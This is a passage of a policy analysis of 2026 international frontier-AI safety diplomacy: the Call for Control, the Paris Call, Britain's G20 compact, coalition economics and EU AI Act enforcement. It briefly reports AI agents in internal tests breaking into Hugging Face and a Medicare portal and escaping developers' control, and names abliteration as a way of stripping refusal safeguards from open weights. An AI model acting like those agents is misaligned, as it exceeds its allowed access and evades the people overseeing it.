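*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees from the Call. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. The next day, Michael Kratsios argued at the UN that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with new global governance structures. Guterres welcomed the Call and repeated its request for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

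### From signatures to expert groups

By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had backed the Call. Støre and Stubb had meanwhile tried to get the signatories to act on it. On 28 October they held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries (the date is from caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu*, 2026). Støre said afterwards that the participants agreed governments could not ignore the warnings.

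According to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, experts from interested countries will study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, offered his country's expertise, particularly in thematic groups. He also raised disinformation and military uses of AI, which the Call does not mention.

Expert groups are a sensible next step, because officials can't negotiate over a "serious safety incident" until someone defines the term. But the public accounts of the meeting give no date for results, and the wish to add subjects such as disinformation and military AI could slow the groups down. These topics are hard, and the participants probably disagree on them more than on reporting a break-in.

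### The Paris Call

France, which was not on the first list of the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, held its own meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The main difference from the Call for Control is that companies signed it too. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the complete text, in which developers accept these commitments:

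- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements.
- They will build mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use".
- They will work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

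"Within their control" is an important limit because OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but Mistral can't do that to an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. For such models, the developers only acknowledged the danger that someone could remove the safeguards, for example by *abliteration*, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

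Governments committed to provide secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who report systemic risks. They also recognised that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". The stated reasons are to protect victims and to give AI companies legal certainty. The second reason may explain why companies could accept a paragraph on liability. Nobody agreed on who should pay for the damage or which country's courts should hear the claims.

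Governments, developers and researchers jointly committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to sharing information and early warnings. Researchers made no separate commitments. The framework is to focus on misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. These are roughly the dangers that ministers named in Seoul in 2024, so the agreement returns to the more precise language used then, though with a smaller group and without the United States.

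The most demanding sentence commits all the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities establish or recognise. Independent outsiders should check this compliance. In the EU this duty refers to concrete requirements, because the AI Office has legal powers and a code of practice. The United States has little federal law setting such standards, so OpenAI and Anthropic have rather few to comply with there.

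### Who signed in Paris?

The companies that signed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Some lists also include the Japanese company Sakana AI. Of the three developers that disclosed break-ins over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta did not. Google and xAI did not sign either, although they and Meta had all signed the White House accord less than six weeks earlier.

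Sources differ on which states signed on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Those nine match the countries whose leaders attended, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color. The Dutch government may have had a later list of signatures or copied the guest list. Of the six states on the Canadian list, all but France had also signed the Call for Control.

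In the French and Dutch versions, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission has little practical effect because the list sets out priorities rather than commitments, but verification is the part of AI governance that companies and governments find hardest to accept. More states signed afterwards, bringing the total to 17 by 20 November.

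US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also leads the American side in the AI talks with Beijing, took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. His presence suggests that the administration wanted to hear, and perhaps influence, what US companies were promising abroad. Still, it didn't stop those companies from signing a text that mentions oversight by national authorities.

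The French presidency described the Paris Call as the first declaration in which AI companies made commitments to promote a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, because companies had already made commitments in Seoul, some of them stricter. The Paris Call has no equivalent of their promise there to hold back a model whose risks they cannot manage. The developers agreed to have a way to stop a model but did not say when they would use it.

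*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Under its text, a company that ignored every commitment would face only criticism, and critics would have trouble proving the breach because the text uses the word "appropriate" so often.

### The two texts compared

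| Subject | Call for Control (21 September) | Paris Call (9 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies should adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators sufficient access | Signatories will build a common evaluation framework; developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incident reports | Governments and regional bodies should share reports of serious safety incidents | Signatories commit to early warning in general and "recognize the value" of timely reports; they will explore a cooperation mechanism |
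| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments recognise that laws should clarify accountability, including across borders |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned, beyond a general call for human control | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, including in training and internal use |
| Institution | UN members should explore creating one | None, apart from the possible cooperation mechanism |
| Deadline | None | None |
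| Enforcement | None | None of its own; relies on national authorities |

The Call for Control is firmer on testing than the text signed in Paris, perhaps because the governments that wrote it were making demands of companies that did not have to sign. Companies took part in Paris, where the demand for independent evaluation ended up with three qualifications. In exchange, Macron got the signatures of people who can shut down a model.

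A law requiring more testing before release would also not have prevented the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, because the agents responsible were already taking part in tests of that general kind inside the company. Without better containment, more tests might have led to other break-ins. The Paris clause on shutdown "during training and internal use" addresses what went wrong more directly, but a shutdown mechanism works only if somebody is watching. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach until weeks later, when it was already over.

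Neither text would have guaranteed Australia an earlier warning. The Call's signatories want governments to share incident reports, but in June no government had one to share. The Paris text covers reports from companies to governments, and OpenAI signed it, so Australian officials could now cite it if the company emails them late again, although it sets no deadline in hours.

### The G7 and the European Union

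The diplomacy began before the break-ins. Political leaders and heads of AI companies talked at the G7 summit in Évian, in the French Alps, on 17 June, when Hugging Face's servers had not yet been breached. The Paris meeting continued those contacts, according to the French presidency, and the Paris Call lists Évian among its foundations. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so Macron could take the subject from Évian to Paris himself. The talks therefore started in a smaller, more official group, but it took the incidents to produce a text with companies' names on it.

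EU ministers discussed a global AI safety agreement in Brussels on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister said the EU should take a common position and start the negotiations itself, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a report by Politico. Hungary had already proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that build advanced models, which is similar to the "employee-like access" in the Australian committee's report. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to have an important part in shaping safety frameworks.

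Other ministers had different priorities. Estonia's Liisa-Ly Pakosta spoke about AI propaganda and autonomous weapons, and Poland's Dariusz Standerski spoke about investment and automated defences against cyber attacks. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Europe has to catch up with the leaders in advanced AI. A government can want both to catch up with the leaders and to restrain them, but the two aims will conflict if a safety rule delays a European model. The ministers stated their intentions but did not adopt a negotiating position that day.

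New warnings had made the discussion more urgent. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) summarises a second essay that Amodei published in November. In it he proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. Anthropic also reported theoretical flaws in the encryption meant to protect data against future quantum computers.

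### Canada wants coalitions

Canada signed both declarations early, and its ministers have been the most explicit about how allies should work together. In a speech at Chatham House, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries that would build secure, democratic technology as well as govern it. Such a coalition would have more choice than one that only writes rules and depends on foreign companies to follow them, though Canada's largest developer, Cohere, is far smaller than OpenAI.

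The Canadian leader, Carney, and the Norwegian leader, Støre, are allies in this campaign, but their proposals resemble quite different institutions. Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" to help set rules and limits. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and which Carney once chaired. Støre compares his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

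### Britain's route through the G20

Britain was not on the September list, even though it hosted the first AI summit. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called Britain "noticeably absent". It does not appear to have publicly joined since.

At the UN that same week, Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, promised that Britain would lead a global agreement. Britain may have stayed off the text because it hopes to broker a deal with Washington, which rejects the kind of UN-backed institution the text proposes. The Paris Call proposes no such institution, and Britain took part in that meeting, whether or not it signed on the day.

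Three days after Paris, British and Norwegian ministers signed a joint statement. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers computing infrastructure and military AI as well as safety. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share knowledge of advanced systems and good practice on testing. The ministers will also look for ways to make British and Norwegian initiatives reinforce each other, which at least reduces the risk of rival campaigns. They committed only to "explore" all this, and the statement creates no rights or obligations.

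Burnham set out his plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. The institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It also said it was highly uncertain.

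A cyber attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before helped Burnham get attention. He said the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but gave no breakdown.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Burnham wants the leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four guardrails:

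1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the wrong hands.

The first three are close to what the signatories in New York and Paris had already asked for. The compact would be new mainly in its membership, since the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which could help a government without its own testers sooner than any compact could. The nearest deadline in any of these initiatives binds only the institute, a British agency, which is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders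 meet in Miami in mid-December.

Governments will probably agree little in Miami itself. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek article by enikos.gr on a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take and that Britain is likely to begin with private talks. One senior figure familiar with the discussions called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing", the phrase European governments use for their group supporting Ukraine. Another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers.

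A coalition of the willing can act without the United States and China, but a G20 leaders' declaration needs every member's consent, and the Trump administration has spent the autumn opposing global rules. Burnham may get something like the New Delhi declaration if he waits for Washington and Beijing, while going ahead with willing governments will produce a third text much like the other two. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, favours trying for the larger agreement, arguing that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board.

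Burnham has a year to find wording that both would accept, but he conceded to the MPs that the world cannot wait that long to act. He can now point out that three American companies have reported in 2026 that their AI systems escaped their control. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the British prime minister could only warn that this might happen.

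## Would a coalition without the United States and China have any leverage?

If Andy Burnham cannot bring the United States and China into his compact, he can still go ahead with willing governments. Their coalition would have to hold together and influence companies based in other countries. It could probably get developers that want to sell to its members to report incidents and give testers some access. Making a developer delay or withhold a model would be much harder.

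### Why coalitions stay small

The first difficulty is free riding, which economists know from environmental treaties. When one country cuts its pollution, its neighbours breathe cleaner air even if they don't cut theirs, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. No court or police force can make a sovereign state join a treaty, and little can make it comply. Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that an agreement has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that countries find it worthwhile to join and comply without an outside enforcer.

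An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose 30 equal states can each take one precaution against AI accidents. A state that takes the precaution loses 3.5 units, and every state, including that one, gains 1. A state acting alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing.

Members of a coalition consider their joint gain instead. Three members together gain 3 from each precaution, but the member taking it loses 3.5, so a coalition of three does nothing either. Four members together gain 4 from each precaution, so all four act. Each member then gains 4 (1 from each precaution) and loses 3.5 by taking its own, for a net gain of 0.5.

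None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the leaver's net gain would fall from 0.5 to 0. But a fifth state has no reason to join. It already gains 4 without acting, and as a member it would net 1.5, which is the 5 it would receive minus the 3.5 it would give up by acting. The coalition therefore stops at four members, and the 30 states together gain 106. If all 30 acted, each would net 26.5, for a total of 795.

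*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similarly gloomy conclusion from two formal models, in which agreements among many countries achieved little. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) is more hopeful about modest agreements. It found that a coalition can be large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only partially. That fits the autumn's two calls for AI safety, which attracted far more than four states but committed them to very little.

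### Benefits for members only

In the example, a state that joins gives up 3.5 and gains 1 from its own precaution, a net loss of 2.5. A coalition can grow if it offers members a benefit worth more than 2.5 and withholds it from outsiders. Suppose members share test results and incident warnings, and each member gains 0.2 from every other member's contribution.

| Members after one more state joins | Its net gain without sharing | Its net gain with sharing | Its net gain if it stays out |
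|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 13 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 12 |
| 14 | 10.5 | 13.1 | 13 |
| 30 | 26.5 | 32.3 | 29 |

The fifth state still prefers to stay out, and so does the thirteenth, but only slightly. Once 13 states have joined, the fourteenth and every later state gain by joining. The governments then need to reach 14 together, which they could do by agreeing that no state's duties begin until 14 have ratified.

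Penalties for outsiders work the same way. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans members from trading the harmful substances with non-members. Barrett explains that under such sanctions every country prefers to take part if enough others do. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate policy, whose members would put tariffs on imports from countries that stayed out.

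An AI safety club could reserve detailed test results, testing tools and training for members while sending urgent warnings about software flaws to every country. Such warnings do the most good if every country receives them. Withholding them would also put members at risk, because an attacker can reach a member through an unprotected outsider's servers.

### The developers are somewhere else

The example assumes that states are equal and that each can take a useful precaution, which isn't true for AI. Norway could pass the world's strictest law on training frontier models and change almost nothing, because nobody trains them there.

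VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that splitting climate talks into small groups does not help, but that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help. By that logic, AI talks should start with the United States and China. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes these two countries the first members of a governing council, which might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development".

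*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes an American-led alternative, a joint project of allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first and eventually carry out most of the largest training runs. Either plan might address more of the danger than a coalition of middle powers could. But both need the US government's cooperation, and a coalition of middle powers is of interest mainly because that cooperation is missing.

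Such a coalition has to change what outsiders do. A government that restricts an American model may face retaliation and lose the use of the model, while every country benefits if the developer responds by making the model safer. Barrett's problem therefore applies to enforcement too, because each member would prefer that another member do it.

### What would make a developer comply?

A *market-access condition* lets a company sell a product in a territory only if the product meets stated requirements. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed one for frontier AI in a Project Syndicate commentary. They want middle powers to make access to their combined markets depend on mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Their candidates include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU member states. Brookings'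 *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) states the general principle that careful developers gain an advantage over careless ones if breaking a safety rule costs more than following it. In the simplest case, a developer complies when the revenue it would otherwise lose in the coalition's markets exceeds the cost of compliance, including the cost of any delay.

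Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives an idea of the size of *R*. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so slightly more than a third of the $4.59 billion total, or at least $1.5 billion, came from abroad. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.29 billion. If the foreign share stayed the same, it was worth about $5.4 billion.

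(Usage figures make the company look more dependent on foreigners than it is. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer usage was outside the United States, but subscriptions brought in only $789 million in 2025.)

No coalition would include all of Anthropic's foreign customers. If one included customers who provide half of the company's foreign revenue, *R* would be about $2.7 billion for six months, or a sixth of the company's total revenue. If tests, audits and delays cost $700 million (an invented figure) over the same period, the company would comply.

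That calculation overstates the coalition's leverage, because it assumes the company is sure that governments will enforce the rule. If the company sees a one-in-four chance of losing the $2.7 billion, its expected loss is $675 million, slightly less than the cost of compliance. The company may also be able to replace the lost sales. Anthropic has had difficulty getting enough computing capacity from its cloud suppliers, according to National Herald's *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion first-half loss, largely from accounting charges*. A company in that position could leave a market, sell the freed capacity to customers at home and lose fairly little.

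The coalition's leverage depends partly on the state of the AI market, and would be greater if demand fell. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $500 billion on computing over a decade, and would owe much of that whether or not it had customers. Losing a sixth of its revenue would hurt a developer that still had to pay for idle data centres.

### The EU's AI Act as a test

The EU already has a condition of this kind. Its AI Act covers companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there (*Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control,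 according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They must report serious incidents, and the European Commission expects them to notify it once they know they are developing such a model.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk, according to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which also reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. Companies have until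 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models already on the market before August 2025, according to EUbusiness.

Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the largest possible fine would be about $138 million. If the company's revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the first half, the limit would rise to nearly $1 billion. A company that expected only a fine might still find paying it cheaper than delaying an important model for months. The power to withdraw a model is therefore the stronger threat, but using it would also hurt European customers more.

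The code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. The signatories include Mistral and, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

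The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company that gives false or incomplete answers can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

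In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the Commission's requests for information. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she thinks companies' warnings about their own models might partly be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. By then the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions.

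Even so, the EU seems to have had direct contact with the companies that Australia lacked. At the end of July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Six weeks later, OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tip-offs. The comparison is imperfect, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on its systems and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. But the companies knew whom to contact in Brussels and that the office would soon be able to fine them.

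### Few other members have a law to enforce

LaForge and Orr's plan needs many governments to adopt rules like the EU's, and few have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the texts of laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in twenty places with no frontier developer, among them the EU, Britain, India and Brazil. It found 382 relevant provisions as of 30 July 2026, 22% of them in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to evaluate their models or had a binding duty in force for them to report serious incidents.

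In eight jurisdictions, including Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, the study found no provision on reporting serious incidents. Those three countries all signed the September call for governments to share such reports. Of LaForge and Orr's candidates outside the EU, South Korea has gone furthest, with a law that sets requirements for the largest models. Brazil's main AI bill has not passed, and Japan and South Africa have no binding law that reaches general-purpose models.

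Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment concludes that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier development. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed the AI Act, enforcement against American developers is politically fragile, and Washington no longer overlooks technology rules as it once did. He thinks these governments would do better to govern how people use AI in their own countries.

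Events since August support him only in part. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, and the office used them within a month. The political test will come if the office orders a company to change or withdraw a popular American model.

### One model for Europe and another for everyone else?

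A European rule protects people elsewhere only if companies apply it there. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) explains that companies often adopt EU rules worldwide because they need access to the European market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels Effect*. The article disputes that worldwide adoption makes the rules legitimate, and countries that had no vote on them can fairly question it too.

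The effect also may not work for AI. After the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and had little reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. Schwab and colleagues report one researcher's argument that companies can more easily limit compliance with AI rules to Europe, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessment. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

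Both arguments can be right about different duties. A developer can easily confine paperwork to Europe, but it can't easily limit a model's training to refuse requests for help with a pathogen to one region. Protecting the model's weights from theft is also hard to confine to Europe, because a stolen copy works in every country. Pre-deployment testing falls in between. A developer could sell the model in the United States while still running the tests Europe required, so Europeans would get it later than Americans. Other countries would still benefit if the developer fixed the problems the tests found.

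### Governments as customers

A government can put safety terms into a purchasing contract without waiting for parliament to pass a law. Japan's procurement guidelines already provide for suppliers to report AI incidents to the public body that buys from them. If a coalition used one standard contract, developers would have fewer terms to negotiate, and a small ministry could insist on conditions it could not obtain alone.

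The contract would need to be large to give a government leverage. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million each, and Reuters reports that many of the company's biggest customers could cut their spending because they have no long-term contract. A buyer of that size can expect a developer to listen, but few governments spend nearly as much on one company's models.

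Banks and insurers could add to the pressure. In the study of twenty jurisdictions, financial supervisors had often made firms take formally voluntary guidance seriously, because a supervisor will raise the matter at the next inspection if a bank ignores it. Supervisors cannot give orders to a developer in California, but they can tell banks what to require before using its models. So far, though, their enforceable guidance covers only what banks do with a system, not the underlying model.

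### Chips and data centres

In theory, the coalition's strongest leverage is the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Most of the factories that use them are in Taiwan, and Anthropic listed this concentration as a risk in its filing, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. Without new machines, American and Chinese developers would eventually run short of better chips.

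A coalition seems unlikely to use this lever over a safety dispute. A ban would take years to affect data centres that already have their chips, and it would hurt careful developers, hospitals and phone makers as well as the company at fault. Taiwan depends on American military support. ASML's machines contain American parts, which helps Washington control where they go, and the United States has drawn several countries important to the chip trade into its own supply-chain group, Pax Silica. Because a ban would do so much damage to the country imposing it, the threat is not very credible. The Netherlands could more plausibly use its position to ask for a seat in negotiations that the United States and China began.

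Data centre sites give governments less leverage, but it is easier to use. AI developers short of computing capacity need land, electricity and planning permission, and National Herald reports that Anthropic has begun to lease data centres directly. A government can attach a condition to one site, as the Australian parliamentary committee recommended, without disrupting the rest of its trade.

But a developer can take its data centre to a country that asks for less. A coalition could prevent this if all its members set the same condition, although each would still be tempted to make a quiet exception for a large investment. The coalition could also lose this leverage if Trump carries out his threat to stop American companies from building abroad. IANS notes that Anthropic has warned investors that future export controls could limit where it builds.

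### Shared testing

Shared testing puts less direct pressure on a developer, but it strengthens the other levers. A government cannot sensibly refuse a model unless it knows what the model can do. If the EU, Britain and Japan shared their test results, a buyer in Chile or Kenya would have better evidence than the developer's own account.

Joint safety research also provokes the least opposition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that plans for an international AI agency face the same obstacles that blocked international control of atomic energy, but that joint research on safety might succeed. It recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing safety forums as a first step. This would weaken the idea of a members-only club, but the coalition might learn more about Chinese models than it would by excluding their makers.

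### Retaliation, withheld models and defectors

The United States can answer a market-access condition with tariffs. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its new tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has shown more resistance. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the EU's digital competition law, and by September the company had changed how it displays search results in Europe. Two cases about different kinds of rules prove little, but they are consistent with the idea that market size matters.

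A coalition could therefore protect its smaller members by promising to treat tariffs on any one of them as a dispute with the whole group. Keeping that promise would be expensive for countries that had no dispute with the United States themselves, and many of them also rely on it for defence.

A company could also refuse to sell. Anthropic showed that it will give up some foreign revenue when, in September 2025, it cut off companies with majority owners in China or other excluded countries, wherever those companies operated. An executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then just over $5 billion, so it gave up perhaps 5% of its sales. The coalition in the earlier example would put about 17% at risk.

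Refusing to sell also invites competition in the longer term. American chatbots have not been available in China, which CNA notes encouraged Chinese companies to build their own. European and Canadian developers would welcome a similar opening. In the meantime, the coalition's hospitals and security teams would have to manage with weaker models while attackers elsewhere used stronger ones. Some customers would turn to Chinese open-weight models, which people can download and which governments therefore find harder to block than a company's service. A safety rule could thus move users to models with fewer safeguards.

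Barrett's theory predicts a danger that members will defect, and the EU is better able to prevent this than any looser coalition. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, so Ireland, where several American technology companies have their European headquarters, cannot attract a developer by enforcing them leniently. The Commission and the EU's courts are in effect the outside enforcer that sovereign states normally lack. A wider group with Canada, Japan and Kenya would have no such enforcer. Its members could copy the EU's rules or accept its test results, but each would decide for itself whether to act on them.

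### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Market access gives a government the least leverage over a model that nobody sells. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in internal tests, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover a model until it is on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Companies may challenge that reading in court, and even if the Commission wins, it can act only after the model has escaped.

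A coalition could try to close the gap by attaching its conditions to the company as well as the product. To sell any model to members, a developer would have to meet standards for containing and monitoring all its models, including those it uses only for research. Medicines regulators similarly inspect foreign factories before they let a drug in. These conditions would give the coalition leverage over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all want foreign customers for their released models, but not over a government laboratory or a company that gained more from using its best model for its own research than it could earn by selling abroad.

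## What can a small state contribute?

The EU has some influence over AI developers because about 450 million people live in its market. A state of five million people has too few customers to put the same pressure on OpenAI, and it usually has no frontier developer to regulate. Small states have still shaped international rules several times, mostly by proposing a rule before the large powers had taken a position and then finding bigger allies.

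### Malta, the islands and Scandinavia

Malta had been a UN member for less than three years when its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, warned in a speech on 1 November 1967 that rich countries would soon be able to mine the deep seabed and put weapons on it. He proposed treating the seabed as the common heritage of mankind, with an international agency in charge. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. In 1982 governments wrote it into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and an authority in Jamaica now regulates seabed mining in international waters.

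Malta acted before anyone was mining the deep seabed, so no company had a business to protect. No treaty settled who owned the seabed. Newly independent countries, which had little prospect of mining it themselves, had many votes in the Assembly. Even so, the convention took effect only in 1994, after industrial countries got its mining terms rewritten. The United States has never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

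Island and low-lying coastal countries founded the Alliance of Small Island States in 1990, and it now has 39 members. When most governments aimed to limit global warming to 2°C, the alliance campaigned for 1.5°C, because some of its members might not survive 2°C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

The islands had three advantages. The climate talks work by consensus, so their objections could hold up a deal. A scientific review that governments had commissioned found in 2015 that 2°C of warming was not a safe limit. And Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a coalition that the EU and eventually the United States joined. The islands won the 1.5°C goal but not the emission cuts needed to meet it, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial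 times.

In *Norm Entrepreneurs: Scandinavia's Role in World Politics* (2002), the political scientist Christine Ingebritsen argued that the Scandinavian countries, though militarily weak and economically dependent, had gained influence over environmental policy, peacemaking and aid. A *norm entrepreneur* tries to persuade others that a new rule is right, and she argued that the Scandinavians' main asset in doing so was that they already practised at home much of what they recommended abroad. By that logic, Norway's appeal for the control of frontier AI would be more persuasive if Norwegian ministries required testing and incident reporting in their own AI contracts.

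Small states will find it harder to shape the rules for AI than the rules for the seabed in 1967, because companies have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. Small states also have no agreed number to campaign for, since governments never finished defining the capability thresholds they discussed in Seoul. But most of the rules for AI are still unwritten, as the seabed rules were in Pardo's time.

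### Hosting and chairing

Convening other governments takes fewer resources than anything else a small state can do. It requires diplomats and a draft text. If the host has no frontier AI developer, other governments also have less reason to suspect it of favouring its own companies.

Norway and Finland, with about 5.6 million people each, launched the Call for Control, and Barbados, with fewer than 300,000, co-hosted the UN's summit in Bridgetown. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, but she was describing the success of her own president's initiative. Switzerland will have a larger opportunity in June 2027, when it can choose the theme of the Geneva summit.

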